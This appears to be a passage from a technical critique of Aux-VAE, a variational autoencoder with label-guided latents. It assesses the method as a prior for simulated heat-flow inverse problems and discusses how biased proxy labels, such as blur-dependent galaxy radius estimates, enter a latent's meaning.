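Suppose one guided latent $u$ and one residual latent $z$ each have a standard Gaussian prior, and a single sensor reads $u + z$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The reading determines the sum precisely but not how much each latent contributes, so their posterior correlation is −0.99 and the standard deviation of $u$ falls only from 1 to 0.71. Adding a second sensor that reads $u - z$ with the same noise removes the correlation and reduces the standard deviation to 0.07. The latents are identical in both cases, so good alignment doesn't guarantee that they will be uncorrelated in the posterior.

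Ganguli and Constantinescu prove a general version for small changes around a reference point. Let $A_u$ and $A_{rec}$ contain the sensitivities of the readings to the two groups of latents, and let $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ be the covariance of the sensor noise. With independent Gaussian priors, the two groups remain independent after the measurement if

$$A_u^\top \Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1} A_{rec} = 0$$

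The two groups must move the readings in perpendicular directions, after weighting by the noise. Whether they do depends on both the sensors and the decoder, and the Aux-VAE penalties don't directly control either.

The method was compared with a plain VAE and two Gaussian processes, which are standard priors for random fields, on two simulated heat-flow problems. One Gaussian process used the correct parameter values, while the other's parameters had to be inferred. In the conductivity problem, the true field came from a Gaussian process, so those priors were correct. In the source problem, the unknown heat source was one large bump plus a few small ones, which a Gaussian process represents poorly. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the field, with the share of points inside the 95% intervals in brackets.

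| Prior | Conductivity (34 sensors) | Source (202 sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| Aux-VAE | 0.358 (97%) | 1.455 (94%) |
| Plain VAE | 0.350 (96%) | 1.729 (68%) |
| Gaussian process, parameters given | 0.340 (98%) | 4.484 (24%) |
| Gaussian process, parameters inferred | 0.358 (91%) | 3.405 (21%) |

When the Gaussian-process prior was correct, all four methods did about equally well. When it was wrong, Aux-VAE had a third of the error of the Gaussian process with given parameters. The plain VAE achieved about 90% of this gain, so most of it came from learning the prior from examples. The guided latents seem to have helped more with the uncertainty than with the error, because the plain VAE's intervals were much too narrow. Aux-VAE was the only method whose uncertainty rose at the small bumps that all four reconstructions missed.

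But only the Gaussian processes had a mistaken prior; both VAEs were trained on thousands of fields of the same kind as the test field. Ganguli and Constantinescu warn that a learned prior can bias the result if its training data lack structures present in the real field, and that this may be harder to notice than a mistake in a classical prior. Each problem also had only one test field.

They count all eight named parameters as recovered because each true value lies within its 95% interval. The next table compares these results with what one could have assumed before any measurement. The third column is calculated from the training ranges, assuming the values are evenly spread.

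| Parameter | True value | Before measurement | After measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity: mean | 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.29 | 0.27 ± 0.22 |
| Conductivity: amount of variation | 0.40 | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.14 |
| Conductivity: horizontal length scale | 0.20 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Conductivity: vertical length scale | 0.15 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Source: strength | 50 | 50 ± 17 | 61.5 ± 17.7 |
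| Source: horizontal position | 0.45 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 0.438 ± 0.069 |
| Source: vertical position | 0.55 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 0.598 ± 0.088 |
| Source: width | 0.080 | 0.080 ± 0.023 | 0.082 ± 0.008 |

The sensor measurements provided essentially no information about three of the four conductivity parameters. The true values of these parameters lie within the intervals because the intervals cover most of the training range. The evidence is better for the source's position and width, for which the measurements narrowed the intervals considerably.

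This also affects the test of separate uncertainty. The average absolute correlation between named parameters and residual latents was 0.030 in the conductivity problem and 0.147 in the source problem, with maxima of 0.57 and 0.47. The conductivity average is low at least partly because parameters that the data don't inform keep their prior independence. With the paper's effective sample sizes (1,046 and 66), sampling noise alone would give independent variables average absolute correlations of about 0.02 and 0.10. So the named parameters and residual latents were mostly separate, but a few pairs were strongly correlated.

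The paper also attributes more efficient sampling to the structured latents. In the conductivity problem, the Aux-VAE run produced the equivalent of 1,046 independent samples, compared with 150 for the plain VAE. But with a sampler that adapts its own path length, the plain VAE did better on both problems (2,519 against 2,144, and 242 against 104).

### When the label is only a proxy

An astronomer's radius estimate is a proxy for the real radius. Write the label as

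$$u = s + b + e$$

where $s$ is the true factor, $b$ is a systematic error that depends on other properties of the image, and $e$ is a random error with mean zero. A squared-error loss is smallest when the latent equals $\mathbb{E}[u|x]$, the average label among images that look like $x$. The same function also has the highest possible correlation with the label. If the image determines both $s$ and $b$, the result is

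$$\mathbb{E}[u|x] = s + b$$

With enough data, the random error averages out, but the systematic error becomes part of the latent's meaning.

This explains why noisy labels did so little damage in the few-labels study. If 10% of the labels are random values from the factor's range, the average label for an evenly spread factor is $0.9s + 0.05$, which is still linear in $s$ and doesn't depend on any other factor. The experiment therefore tested only random mistakes and didn't cover biased measurements.

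Suppose instead that the measuring method overestimates the radius of blurred galaxies, so that $u = r + 0.3p + e$, where the radius $r$ and the blur $p$ are independent with variance 1. The radius latent then encodes $r + 0.3p$. Its correlation with the true radius is 0.96 and its consistency score is 0.92, so a scatterplot would look excellent. But a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same galaxy would give different radii. If the blur has no label, comparing latents with labels cannot reveal the error.

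If the point spread function (PSF) has a label, the radius latent's correlation with it is 0.29, and Aux-VAE's decorrelation penalty would push the latent towards the true radius. The same penalty pushes the latent away from the truth when radius and flux are really correlated. The labels alone can't distinguish a real correlation from one caused by measurement error, so deciding whether to penalize a correlation requires outside knowledge. Here, the blur comes from the instrument, so a galaxy's real size shouldn't depend on it.

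A summary computed from the image can be a proxy even if it contains no random error. For example, the total light in the frame underestimates the flux of a galaxy that extends beyond the frame, so a latent could match this label perfectly and still give the wrong flux. Ganguli and Constantinescu make a similar distinction for inverse problems: if $u$ is a real input to the process that generated the field, the posterior describes uncertainty about that input, but if $u$ is a summary, the posterior describes uncertainty about the summary.

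Random error still matters when choosing the prior variance. If the label's error has variance $\nu$ and the factor is spread widely, the factor given a label $u$ is distributed roughly as $\mathcal{N}(u, \nu)$. This suggests setting $\tau^2 = \nu$, or using a separate value for each galaxy if the catalogue gives error bars. The published rules do not account for label accuracy. With a label error of 0.1, the $1/n$ rule adds an average penalty of 82 nats per galaxy even if the latent is exactly right, and the encoder can avoid it only by memorizing the errors in its training labels.

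A simulator can help test for systematic error in the labels. GalSim can draw galaxies of known radius, and the astronomers' measuring procedure can then estimate each galaxy's radius from its image. After a model is trained on these estimates, its latent can be compared with both the estimated and the true radius at several levels of blur. If the latent follows the estimate where the two differ, the model has learned the bias.
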